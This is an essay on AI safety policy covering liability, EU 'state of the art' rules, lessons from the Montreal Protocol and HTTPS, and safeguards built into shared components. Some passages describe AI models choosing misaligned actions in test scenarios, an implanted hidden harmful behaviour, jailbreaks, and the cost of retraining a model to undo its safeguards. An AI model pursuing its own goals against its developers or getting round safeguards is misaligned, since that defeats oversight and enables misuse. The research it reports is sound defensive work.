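Courts can also require companies to use available technology, though usually only after someone has suffered harm. In March 1928 the tugs *T. J. Hooper* and *Montrose* were towing coal barges from Virginia to New York when a gale sank two of the barges off New Jersey. Most tug companies didn't supply radios, and neither tug had a working one, so the captains missed forecasts that should have led them to seek shelter.

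Judge Learned Hand held in *The T. J. Hooper* (1932) that two tugs were unseaworthy because they lacked working radios, even if carrying them was not the industry's custom. Radios were cheap and reliable, and he wrote that an entire industry "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices". But the trial judge had found that most tugs did carry radios, because captains brought their own, so these two may also have fallen short of the industry's custom.

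By the same reasoning, an AI developer couldn't excuse weak safeguards by pointing out that its competitors' were just as weak. In a later case, Hand suggested that leaving out a precaution is negligent if

$$B < P \times L$$

where $B$ is the cost of the precaution, $P$ is the probability of harm without it, and $L$ is the size of the loss. Suppose filters add 0.8% to the $1 billion a year that a company spends running its models, which comes to $8 million. If they prevent a one-in-10,000 annual chance of a $100 billion disaster, they save $10 million a year on average, so leaving them out is negligent. $L$ includes strangers' losses as well as the developer's own. But a court has to connect the disaster to a particular model first, and it can't collect more than the developer owns.

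### "State of the art" in European AI law

The EU's AI Act places special duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk, currently those trained with more than $10^{25}$ calculations. Developers must evaluate these models with protocols and tools "reflecting the state of the art" (quoted in *Global AI Governance Overview*, 2025). They must also reduce the risks, but the Act doesn't mention the state of the art in that requirement.

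The safety and security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) distinguishes "best practice", which is what developers themselves accept as the best way to assess and reduce risks, from "state of the art", which is the forefront of research, governance and technology beyond that. Companies that sign must use at least state-of-the-art methods to evaluate their models and estimate the risks, but their safeguards need only be "appropriate", which includes being robust enough against jailbreaks.

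So a developer might have to run the best available jailbreak test without having to install the best available filter. An introductory clause narrows this gap by stating that appropriate measures will often mean at least the state of the art, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk. Another clause says that if a developer gets equal or better results more efficiently by other means, its method should be considered for wider adoption. This is the closest the chapter comes to requiring other companies to adopt one company's discovery.

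The Code also exempts a model from its rules on security against theft if anyone can already download a more capable one. This is weakest-link reasoning, since protecting one model from theft achieves little when a better one is publicly available.

Companies don't have to sign the Code, and can show that they comply with the Act in other ways. Developers can use the Code as evidence of compliance until formal European standards exist, but the Code states that following it isn't conclusive proof. Under the Act, a "presumption of conformity" comes from following those standards. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) and AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* therefore overstate the Code's legal effect when they say that following it creates this presumption.

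Google and xAI both signed the safety chapter in 2025, while Meta refused to sign the Code at all. A year later FAR.AI found hundreds of universal jailbreaks on Google's and xAI's models. This suggests that signing hadn't brought their safeguards up to the level of the best. It doesn't prove that either company broke its commitments, because the Code lets each company set and justify its own criteria for acceptable risk.

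Eder, Oueslati and colleagues (2026) point out in *Determining the State of the Art in General-Purpose AI Risk Management* that neither the Act nor the Code explains how to decide whether a method is state of the art. They argue that developers can't be the only judges, since the state of the art goes beyond what developers already accept. Under their proposal, anyone could submit evidence for a method. The EU's AI Office would then assess whether developers could feasibly use it, whether its benefits justified the burden, and whether outsiders could check the claims. The Future Society, a nonprofit that helped write the proposal, wants the AI Office to keep a register of methods that qualify, with restricted access to sensitive details.

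A register would do for AI roughly what the EPA's ranking does for factories. To complete the process, the AI Office would also need to give developers a deadline for adopting each newly listed method, and cover safeguards as well as tests.

The Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models only since August 2026, by up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models on sale before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. In late 2026, developers still had no body of decisions showing what the state of the art requires in practice.

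American state laws require less. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe how the developer incorporates recognised standards and industry best practices, but the law doesn't require the developer to match the best safeguards in use. New York's RAISE Act takes a similar approach, and the audits that Illinois will require from 2028 don't by themselves create a duty to match the leaders either.

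### Whether discoverers gain or lose

In the five-developer game, a small doubt about whether the others would adopt was enough to stop the discoverer from searching. A law that made their adoption certain would remove that doubt, and the research would go ahead.

However, the law also binds the developer that discovers a safeguard. Suppose the safeguard would cost that developer 12 to run and save it 5 in harm to its own business. The developer could publish the discovery and not use the safeguard if there were no such law. Under the law, proving that the safeguard works creates a duty to use it, which would leave the developer 7 worse off, so it may well keep the discovery to itself.

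Companies can also agree not to develop better safety methods. If one firm's success can raise every firm's legal duties, they all have a reason to hold back together. In 1969 the US Justice Department sued the main American carmakers, accusing them of having conspired since the 1950s not to compete in developing and installing pollution controls. The companies settled without admitting to a conspiracy.

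The incentive reverses if the discoverer can comply more cheaply than its rivals. Suppose the required safeguard costs the discoverer 12 and its rivals 20, and the discoverer gains 8 in profit from their customers as a result. It then has a net gain of 1 instead of a net loss of 7. This rewards useful research, but also gives a leading developer a reason to lobby for rules that only its own method can easily satisfy.

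The Clean Air Act protects plants that cut their emissions early. A plant that cuts them by 90% before EPA proposes a standard can get six extra years to meet it. A plant that has already installed the best available controls gets five years from installation to comply. EPA bases the limit on the average emissions of the best 12% of plants, but it leaves out plants that have only recently reached the lowest achievable emissions, so a breakthrough doesn't immediately tighten the limit. These periods would have to be much shorter for AI developers, because their safeguards become outdated much faster.

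A badly written rule can also keep developers using an outdated method. If the law had required Anthropic's 2025 filters by name, developers might have been stuck with a design that used far more computing than its replacement. When EPA prescribes equipment, it must accept any alternative that a plant proves is at least as effective. A performance standard such as FAR.AI's avoids this problem, though regulators would have to keep changing the official test.

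### Reaching developers abroad

A national law binds only companies that operate or sell in that country, but if the market is large, that can be most of the industry. California regulated car exhaust before any other state, in 1965, and Congress let it keep stricter standards than the rest of the country, as *California Out in Front* recounts. Carmakers had to meet those standards to sell cars in California, wherever they built the cars.

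The AI Act likewise applies to any developer that offers its models in the EU. In the holdout example, a developer with an adoption cost of 60 would lose 10 by joining the others. If the EU made adoption a condition of selling there, and access to that market were worth more than 10 to the developer, it would adopt without a side payment. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggests that the Code's safety chapter could influence what people expect of frontier developers worldwide.

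But a developer could switch the safeguards on only for European users. That wouldn't protect Europeans from an attacker who uses the model from somewhere else, whereas cleaner cars sold only in California still cleaned the air there. A condition on market access protects better against misuse if it covers the developer's models everywhere.

Countries faced a similar problem with chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals that damage the ozone layer and were used in refrigerators and spray cans. If some countries stopped making CFCs, producers elsewhere could take their customers. The Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty, therefore made members stop trading CFCs with countries that hadn't joined.

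In the earlier ten-country example, each adoption cost the adopting country 1.4 and gave all ten countries a benefit of 1 each, and only two countries joined the agreement. Suppose an outsider also loses 0.1 for every member that refuses to trade with it. With two members, a third country still gets more by staying out (1.8) than by joining (1.6). Once there are five members, an outsider gets 4.5 by staying out and 4.6 by joining, so the remaining countries join. Trade restrictions can therefore stop free riding once enough countries have joined, but getting that many to join is still a problem.

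Poorer countries had ten extra years to comply and help from a fund. C2ES (2015), an American climate policy organisation, explains that the fund compensated them for lost revenue when they closed CFC plants early, and let them decide how to spend the money. China put part of its compensation towards a factory making a CFC substitute. Patents were also less of an obstacle because some had begun to expire by the time these countries' obligations took effect.

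The chemical company DuPont, which made CFCs, told Congress in 1987 that the science wasn't conclusive, according to the Centre for Public Impact's *The Montreal Protocol*. In 1988 it announced that it would stop making them, and it went on to sell substitutes. By 2010, the world had phased out 98% of ozone-depleting chemicals. The chemist Mario Molina, who shared a Nobel Prize for his work on these chemicals, wrote that the Montreal Protocol was the first treaty every nation had ratified and called it one of the most successful of any kind (Molina, 2017).

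Some of the substitutes turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, so in 2016 the members agreed to cut those too. *More to offer from the Montreal protocol* (2024) reports that these cuts could reduce global warming by up to 0.4°C. AI safeguards could also have harmful side effects, so a treaty that required particular safeguards would need a way to replace them.

Some producers also cheated. By sampling the air, scientists found that emissions of one banned chemical, CFC-11, were rising although countries reported no production. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *The atmosphere is not following protocol* describes how they traced the emissions to eastern Asia, where investigators then found factories in China breaking the rules. These emissions slowed the ozone layer's recovery but didn't cancel what other countries had achieved, because each emitter adds only its own share of the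 damage. With misuse of AI, a single developer that cheats can do much more harm, and air sampling can't detect it.

Trade restrictions would also be harder to apply to AI. Customs officers can stop a cylinder of gas, but not the download of an open-weight model. A ban on paid access would hurt a company that needs foreign customers but have little effect on one that gives its model away.

National security exemptions could also weaken such rules at home. The Clean Air Act lets the president exempt a plant for two years at a time if the necessary technology isn't available and national security requires it. In 2025 President Trump used this power to exempt dozens of coal-fired power stations. If an AI law had the same clause, any leading developer could argue that safeguards were helping a foreign rival overtake it.

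### Principles first, rules later

A law can require a specific measure or result, or it can set a general principle, such as keeping models safe, and leave developers to work out how. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) recommends starting mostly with principles while regulators and outside experts watch closely how companies apply them. Specific rules are easier to enforce, but they become outdated and encourage box-ticking. As regulators learn more, they can make the requirements more specific.

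Schuett and colleagues assume that many safety practices are still new, that regulators know less than developers, and that regulators are better at judging a company's methods than at writing detailed rules. They also assume that developers' incentives don't match the public interest, so they want close supervision. They accept that more rules could be better if these assumptions are wrong.

Vague principles also make the adoption stage harder. In the experiment by Carlsson and colleagues, groups that needed every student to reach a threshold usually failed when the threshold was very uncertain. A developer told only to be "appropriate" has to guess both what the regulator wants and what its competitors will think the regulator wants.

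The best choice therefore depends on the risk. Several developers already stop the known attacks that could make a model help with chemical weapons, so a regulator could now require a specific result by a deadline. For models that might hide their goals, nobody has a measure good enough to put in a rule, so the best legal requirement is probably a general principle with close supervision.

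## Building safety into base models, tools and infrastructure

A law has to make each developer comply. Another approach is to build the protection into something many developers already use, so that they get it without having to decide to adopt it.

Suppose 200 companies build chatbots on the same base model. If each has a 95% chance of adding a safeguard, independently of the rest, the chance that all 200 add it is less than 1 in 28,000. Now suppose the base model comes with the safeguard, and each company has a 0.1% chance of removing it. The chance that all 200 keep it is 82%. The base model's developer has made one decision in place of 200, and companies now have to make an effort to remove the safeguard rather than to add it.

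### How web traffic became encrypted

When a browser loads a page over plain HTTP, anyone on the network between the user and the site can read or change the data. HTTPS prevents this by encrypting the connection. To offer it, a site needs a certificate, in which an organisation called a certificate authority confirms who controls the site's address. Certificates used to cost money, and installing one took some technical skill, so many sites didn't offer HTTPS.

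Let's Encrypt, a certificate authority run by the nonprofit Internet Security Research Group, issued its first certificate in September 2015. Its certificates are free, and software can install and renew them automatically. Aas, Barnes and colleagues report in *Let's Encrypt* (2019) that web server software, large hosting platforms and content delivery networks all added support for this automation.

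Many site owners got encryption because their hosting company had set it up. *How to bring HTTPS to the masses*, a study of Let's Encrypt's first year, attributes 68% of the service's growth to hosting companies. The website builder Squarespace and the online-shop platform Shopify later adopted Let's Encrypt too. ISRG (2025) says this contributed significantly to Let's Encrypt issuing a million certificates in a day for the first time, in September 2018.

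Browsers then made it embarrassing for sites not to use HTTPS by warning their visitors. VentureBeat's *Chrome will start marking all HTTP sites as not secure in July* (2018) describes how Google's Chrome phased in its warnings. In January 2017 it began labeling HTTP pages "Not secure" if they collected passwords or credit card numbers. It extended the label to HTTP pages where users entered any data that October, and to all HTTP pages in July 2018.

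The following figures come from ISRG (2019), Google's *A milestone for Chrome security* and Thompson, Acer and colleagues' *HTTPS by default* (2025).

| What used HTTPS | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Page loads worldwide (ISRG) | 39% in 2015 | Over 80% in 2019 |
| Chrome traffic on Android (Google) | 42% in 2016 | 76% in July 2018 |
| Top 100 websites, by default (Google) | 37 in 2016 | 83 in July 2018 |
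| Chrome page loads (Thompson and colleagues) | 30–45% in 2015 | 95–99% around 2020 |

The sources don't agree exactly. ISRG's 2025 account puts the starting point below 30%, and its worldwide figure, based on Firefox users, has stayed near 80% while Chrome's went higher. Free certificates and the warnings also overlapped, so the figures don't show how much each contributed. In *A Note from our Executive Director* (2025), ISRG's director, Josh Aas, accepts that Let's Encrypt can't claim all the credit. But every series shows a large rise within a few years, even though no law required it.

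Progress then largely stopped. The last few percent still matter because, as Thompson and colleagues, who work on Chrome's security, point out, an attacker needs only one insecure page load to get a foothold. Many of the remaining sites use HTTP only for an instant before redirecting to HTTPS, so users never see the warning. Many of the organisations responsible could switch without much difficulty, but nobody there had given it any attention.

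A strict default becomes practical once most people have adopted the protection. In October 2025, Google announced that from October 2026 Chrome would by default ask for the user's permission before first opening any public site without HTTPS. In a trial, the median user saw less than one such warning a week. In 2015, when most page loads were still insecure, the same rule would have made the browser nearly unusable.

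AI misuse is a harder problem than web encryption. A bank and the visitors to its website both want a secure connection, so neither has a reason to turn encryption off. In AI misuse, the user is the attacker and will remove a safeguard if it isn't too much trouble. Chrome can also check whether each connection is encrypted, but a chatbot's users can't easily check how its developer trained it.

### Where protection can go in AI

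AI products also depend on components from other suppliers. These components vary a lot in what protection the supplier can build in and who can remove it.

| Component | Who controls it | What they can build in | Who can remove it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Whoever collects the data set | Filters for dangerous material, examples of good behaviour | Developers that collect their own data |
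| Base model | Its developer | Missing knowledge, good habits | Anyone with the weights, by further training |
| Classifiers and test software | Companies, nonprofits and government institutes that publish them | Filters and safety tests that run by default | Any developer that switches them off |
| Cloud services | A few large companies | Filters on hosted models, conditions for customers | The cloud company, or a customer that moves elsewhere |
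| Chips | A few designers and manufacturers | Limits on who can buy or use large numbers of them | Owners who find a way round the limits |

Of these, training data shapes a model's behaviour at the earliest stage. If the publisher of a popular data set removes instructions for making weapons, every developer that uses the data set benefits. Bengio and colleagues list shared filters of this kind as a research priority for biological and chemical security. They also describe careful selection of training data as the safeguard currently hardest to remove from an open-weight model.

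### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested how well filtering works. The researchers, from the nonprofit laboratory EleutherAI, Britain's AI Security Institute and Oxford, trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. The models had the same design and were trained on the same amount of text, 550 billion tokens, but some were trained only on filtered text.

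The filter had two stages. First, a program searched for words on a list drawn from 24,453 scientific documents related to biological threats. More than 90% of documents contained too few of these words to need further checking. A small classifier then selected which of the rest to exclude. It used less than 1% as much computing as training the model. The strictest version skipped the classifier and removed every document the word list had flagged, 8.4% of the main data set.

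The filtered models did much worse on questions about potentially dangerous biology, and O'Brien and colleagues saw no loss of unrelated abilities. They then tried to restore this knowledge by training the models on 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text. The filtered models resisted this for up to 10,000 training steps, more than ten times as long as models with the best safeguards added after training.

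Safeguards added after training can disappear even when nobody is trying to remove them. O'Brien and colleagues tested circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a model's internal processing of dangerous topics. It quickly lost its effect when they trained the model further on harmless Wikipedia articles. A company that adapted such a model to its own documents might remove the protection without noticing. The same training had no effect on what the filtered models knew about dangerous biology.

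But 10,000 steps isn't much for a determined attacker. The attack took about 17 hours on two chips, which would cost $340 at $10 per chip-hour. O'Brien and colleagues think good data would be harder to get than computing power. The biology questions and related data sets cost over $200,000 to make, even though they contain only fairly harmless stand-ins for dangerous knowledge. Nobody has measured how much truly dangerous material an attacker would need.

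Filtered models can still use information they are given, and they did well on the questions when the researchers included a passage containing the answer. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood both further training and a supplied passage. This weakness matters less if the attacker could have read and understood the passage alone. For a closed model, the ability to use supplied information can be useful, because the developer could let approved biologists connect the model to a restricted database while everyone else uses it without the database.

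Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) re-examined two of these models in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* and argue that the measured resistance may not come from the missing knowledge. If they are right, a good filter doesn't guarantee that a model will be hard to retrain.

### Training against the knowledge as well

Filters always miss something, and a model can learn part of a subject from related ones. Glarou and Jaggi (2026) therefore combined filtering with active suppression in *DETER*. They used medicine as a harmless substitute for a dangerous subject and removed the fifth of the training text that was most medical. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step in the opposite direction on some of the removed documents, which made the model slightly worse at predicting medical text.

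They measured resistance by counting how many tokens of medical papers it took to bring each model back to the level of an unfiltered one.

| Model size (parameters) | Filtering only | Filtering, then unlearning after training | Filtering with suppression during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 million tokens | 0.17 million | 0.39 million |
| 521 million | 0.12 million | 0.16 million | 1.58 million |
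| 1.03 billion | 0.10 million | 0.15 million | 2.09 million |

At the largest size, suppression during training made the knowledge about 20 times harder to restore than filtering alone did. Unlearning, which tries to remove knowledge from a finished model, added very little at any size. The advantage of suppression grew as the models got larger, although even the largest, at a billion parameters, is tiny by commercial standards.

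Even 2.09 million tokens is only about sixteen books of 100,000 words each. These amounts are far smaller than the 305 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, but Glarou and Jaggi measured how well small models predicted medical papers, while O'Brien and colleagues asked larger models specific questions. Neither experiment shows how much text would restore a dangerous ability in a leading model, but both suggest that protection added early in training lasts longer than protection added at the end.

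Suppression also had a side effect of making the models somewhat worse at biology, the subject closest to medicine, though much less so than at medicine itself. Customers can switch to another company if only one makes a mistake like this, but if the mistake is in a base model that hundreds of companies use, most of the products available to biologists may have the same gap.

### Adding examples of good behaviour

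Filtering training data seems to work better for removing knowledge than for preventing bad behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues found that models another project had trained without toxic and harmful text didn't consistently resist attacks better than unfiltered ones. They guess that technical knowledge comes from a small number of documents, whereas a model needs no precise knowledge to be rude or to attempt a harmful request.

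Tice and colleagues tried adding text instead. They had Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 write 4,174 short scenarios, based on texts about AI safety, in which an AI must choose between two actions. In one scenario, the AI is designing its successor and can give it either the developers' goals or its own. They then had other language models write millions of documents, including news articles, stories and research papers, in which AI systems face similar choices and behave well. These documents made up about 1% of the training text for a model of the same size as those in *Deep Ignorance*.

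Tice and colleagues found that an ordinary base model chose the bad action 45% of the time. With the extra documents, this fell to 9%. Removing most discussion of AI from the training text lowered the rate only to 31%, and adding documents about badly behaved AI raised it to 51%. The model might have memorised what to do, because the extra documents covered the same situations as these questions, but the rate also fell from 40% to 6% on separate questions with no matching documents.

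Most of the difference remained after the later training that turns a base model into a chatbot. When the researchers instructed the chatbots to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary chatbot chose badly 34% of the time, and the one with the extra documents did so 9% of the time.

A developer doesn't have to start from scratch to use this method. Tice and colleagues got most of the benefit by adding the documents only in the last 10% of base-model training. A short extra round of training on a finished base model also worked well, so a company could download another developer's model and do this itself. Unfortunately, documents about badly behaved AI also took effect when added late, making models worse in a way that later training didn't fully correct.

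Tice and colleagues argue that developers are more likely to use a safety technique if it fits their existing training process and barely reduces the model's ability. Their method needs only some extra text, with no new algorithm or change to the model's design. Average ability fell only slightly, though scores on two of the seven tests dropped by 11 points when the extra text was present throughout training. They offer their claim about adoption as advice and didn't survey developers, but the history of HTTPS supports it. Let's Encrypt spread largely because it fitted into software that hosting companies already ran.

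The evidence about behaviour is weaker than it looks. Choosing between two written options is much easier than behaving well through days of independent work, and models of this size can't work independently for that long. Training was also too expensive to repeat, so some of the differences could be due to chance. The gap between 45% and 9% is probably too large to be due to chance, but a similar gap may not appear in a far more capable model.

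### Classifiers, clouds and chips

A free safety classifier is the closest equivalent to a free certificate. Meta's Llama Guard, for example, is a downloadable model that labels prompts and answers as safe or unsafe. A small company can add it to its chatbot without hiring a safety team. If the popular software for running open-weight models turned on such a filter by default, many companies would probably leave it on, though an attacker running a private copy could turn it off in minutes.

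Software for testing models can also include safety checks. Many researchers measure ability with EleutherAI's free Language Model Evaluation Harness, which O'Brien and colleagues used in their experiments. If tools like this ran a few safety tests alongside every ability test, developers would have to leave out the safety results deliberately, and readers might notice. The tests would reveal weak safeguards, but developers would still have to fix them.

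Cloud companies could do more to filter the inputs and outputs of models they host for customers. They can do this even when a model's weights are public, which restores a protection that is lost when people download the model. But customers can also rent only the chips and run whatever they like on them. To stop that, a cloud company would have to inspect its customers' private work, which even honest customers would dislike.

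Chips offer the least detailed control. A chip multiplies numbers, and the calculations look much the same whether a model is explaining photosynthesis or nerve gas. Chip makers could instead help limit who trains very large models, or help verify how much computing a developer has used. But features built into new chips would not affect those already in use, and a government that owns a data centre has plenty of time to look for a way around them.

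Bengio and colleagues similarly conclude that responsibility for the safety of AI agents, which can act on other computer systems, is spread across developers, the companies that deploy the agents, cloud providers and open-source projects. None of these groups can make agents safe alone.

### Developers that build their own components

Building safety into shared components works best for companies that depend on them, and frontier developers depend on them least. Google and xAI, the two that did badly in FAR.AI's test, train their own base models, so a safer public base model would not have changed either result. Google also sells cloud services and designs its own AI chips, so if cloud companies and chip designers imposed rules, Google would partly be supervising itself.

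Frontier developers can still copy the methods. O'Brien and colleagues note that several have mentioned filtering their training data, but none had said exactly what they removed or how well it worked. Each company has to make its own decision about adoption, and its competitors can't easily check what it decided.

Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues (2025), who work for the AI company Martian, propose in *Position* that any laboratory releasing a frontier model be required to publish a small version, between 0.5% and 5% of its size, within three months. Outside researchers could develop safety methods on the small model, and the laboratory could transfer them to the large one. *Position* estimates the cost at about $93,000 for a model with 8 billion parameters.

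They cite an experiment in which researchers gave a small model a hidden harmful behaviour and found an adjustment to its internal numbers that almost eliminated it. When the researchers transferred the adjustment to models up to about six times larger, it cut the behaviour from nearly 100% of cases to under 5%. But the largest of these models had only 3 billion parameters, so the result is weak evidence that such methods will transfer reliably to frontier models. The proposal would make a technique easier to discover and cheaper to apply, but laboratories could still choose not to use it.

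Shared components may therefore improve safety most among the hundreds of smaller companies behind the frontier. Those companies matter more as open-weight models become capable enough to be used in serious attacks. The most dangerous abilities appear first in a few private models, and somebody still has to persuade or compel each of their developers to adopt safeguards.

### When everyone has the same flaw

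Developers who share a component also share its weaknesses, but this isn't always worse than using separate components. Suppose ten developers each build their own filter, and a new kind of jailbreak has an independent 10% chance of defeating each one. An attacker who can choose among the ten models has a 65% chance of finding at least one whose filter fails. If all ten developers use the same filter, the attacker's chance is 10%.

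The shared filter loses this advantage if it is easier to break. Attackers who can download it can practise on their own copy, where no developer can notice them or close their accounts. If this raised the chance of failure above 65%, ten separate filters would be safer. When a shared filter fails, all ten models lose its protection at once, so an attacker who knows how to use only one of them still gets through.

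Partial protection helps more against accidents, so a shared flaw does more damage. Tice and colleagues found a mild example. They used safety examples from three public collections in the later stages of training, and these mostly cover misuse and offensive content. Their best-behaved model then did slightly worse in the scenarios about deception and seeking power. They attribute this to the mismatch in topics and call for public data sets on those dangers. Until those exist, other developers that rely on the same collections may have the same gap.

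The web similarly depends on Let's Encrypt. By 2019 it had more valid certificates than all other browser-trusted certificate authorities combined, according to *Let's Encrypt*. Certificates expire, so if it stopped issuing them for long enough, browsers would warn people away from hundreds of millions of sites. Website owners can reduce this risk by keeping a second authority ready, and AI companies could likewise combine a shared filter with their own.

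### Who controls the shared components

So many people use Chrome that Google could change how website owners behaved by updating the browser, and in that case its decision made users safer. But a cloud company with the power to refuse unsafe developers could also refuse a competitor by claiming that the competitor's model is unsafe. The largest cloud companies sell AI models themselves, so they would have a reason to do this.

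One alternative is to put a public body in charge. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* proposed a national trust that would collect text from the internet and license it to commercial AI developers for a share of their revenue. The trust was mainly meant to share the profits of AI, but it could also require audits as a condition of access. Developers that lost access would struggle to train leading models, so the trust would have a lot of bargaining power.

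That power would need limits too, since a government could use it to punish companies it dislikes or to control what models can discuss. The proposal includes trustees with varied views and regular reports to the legislature. It also acknowledges that the trust would have less bargaining power if developers could train their models on text written by other models. Unless other countries set up similar trusts, their developers could keep collecting the same web pages for free.
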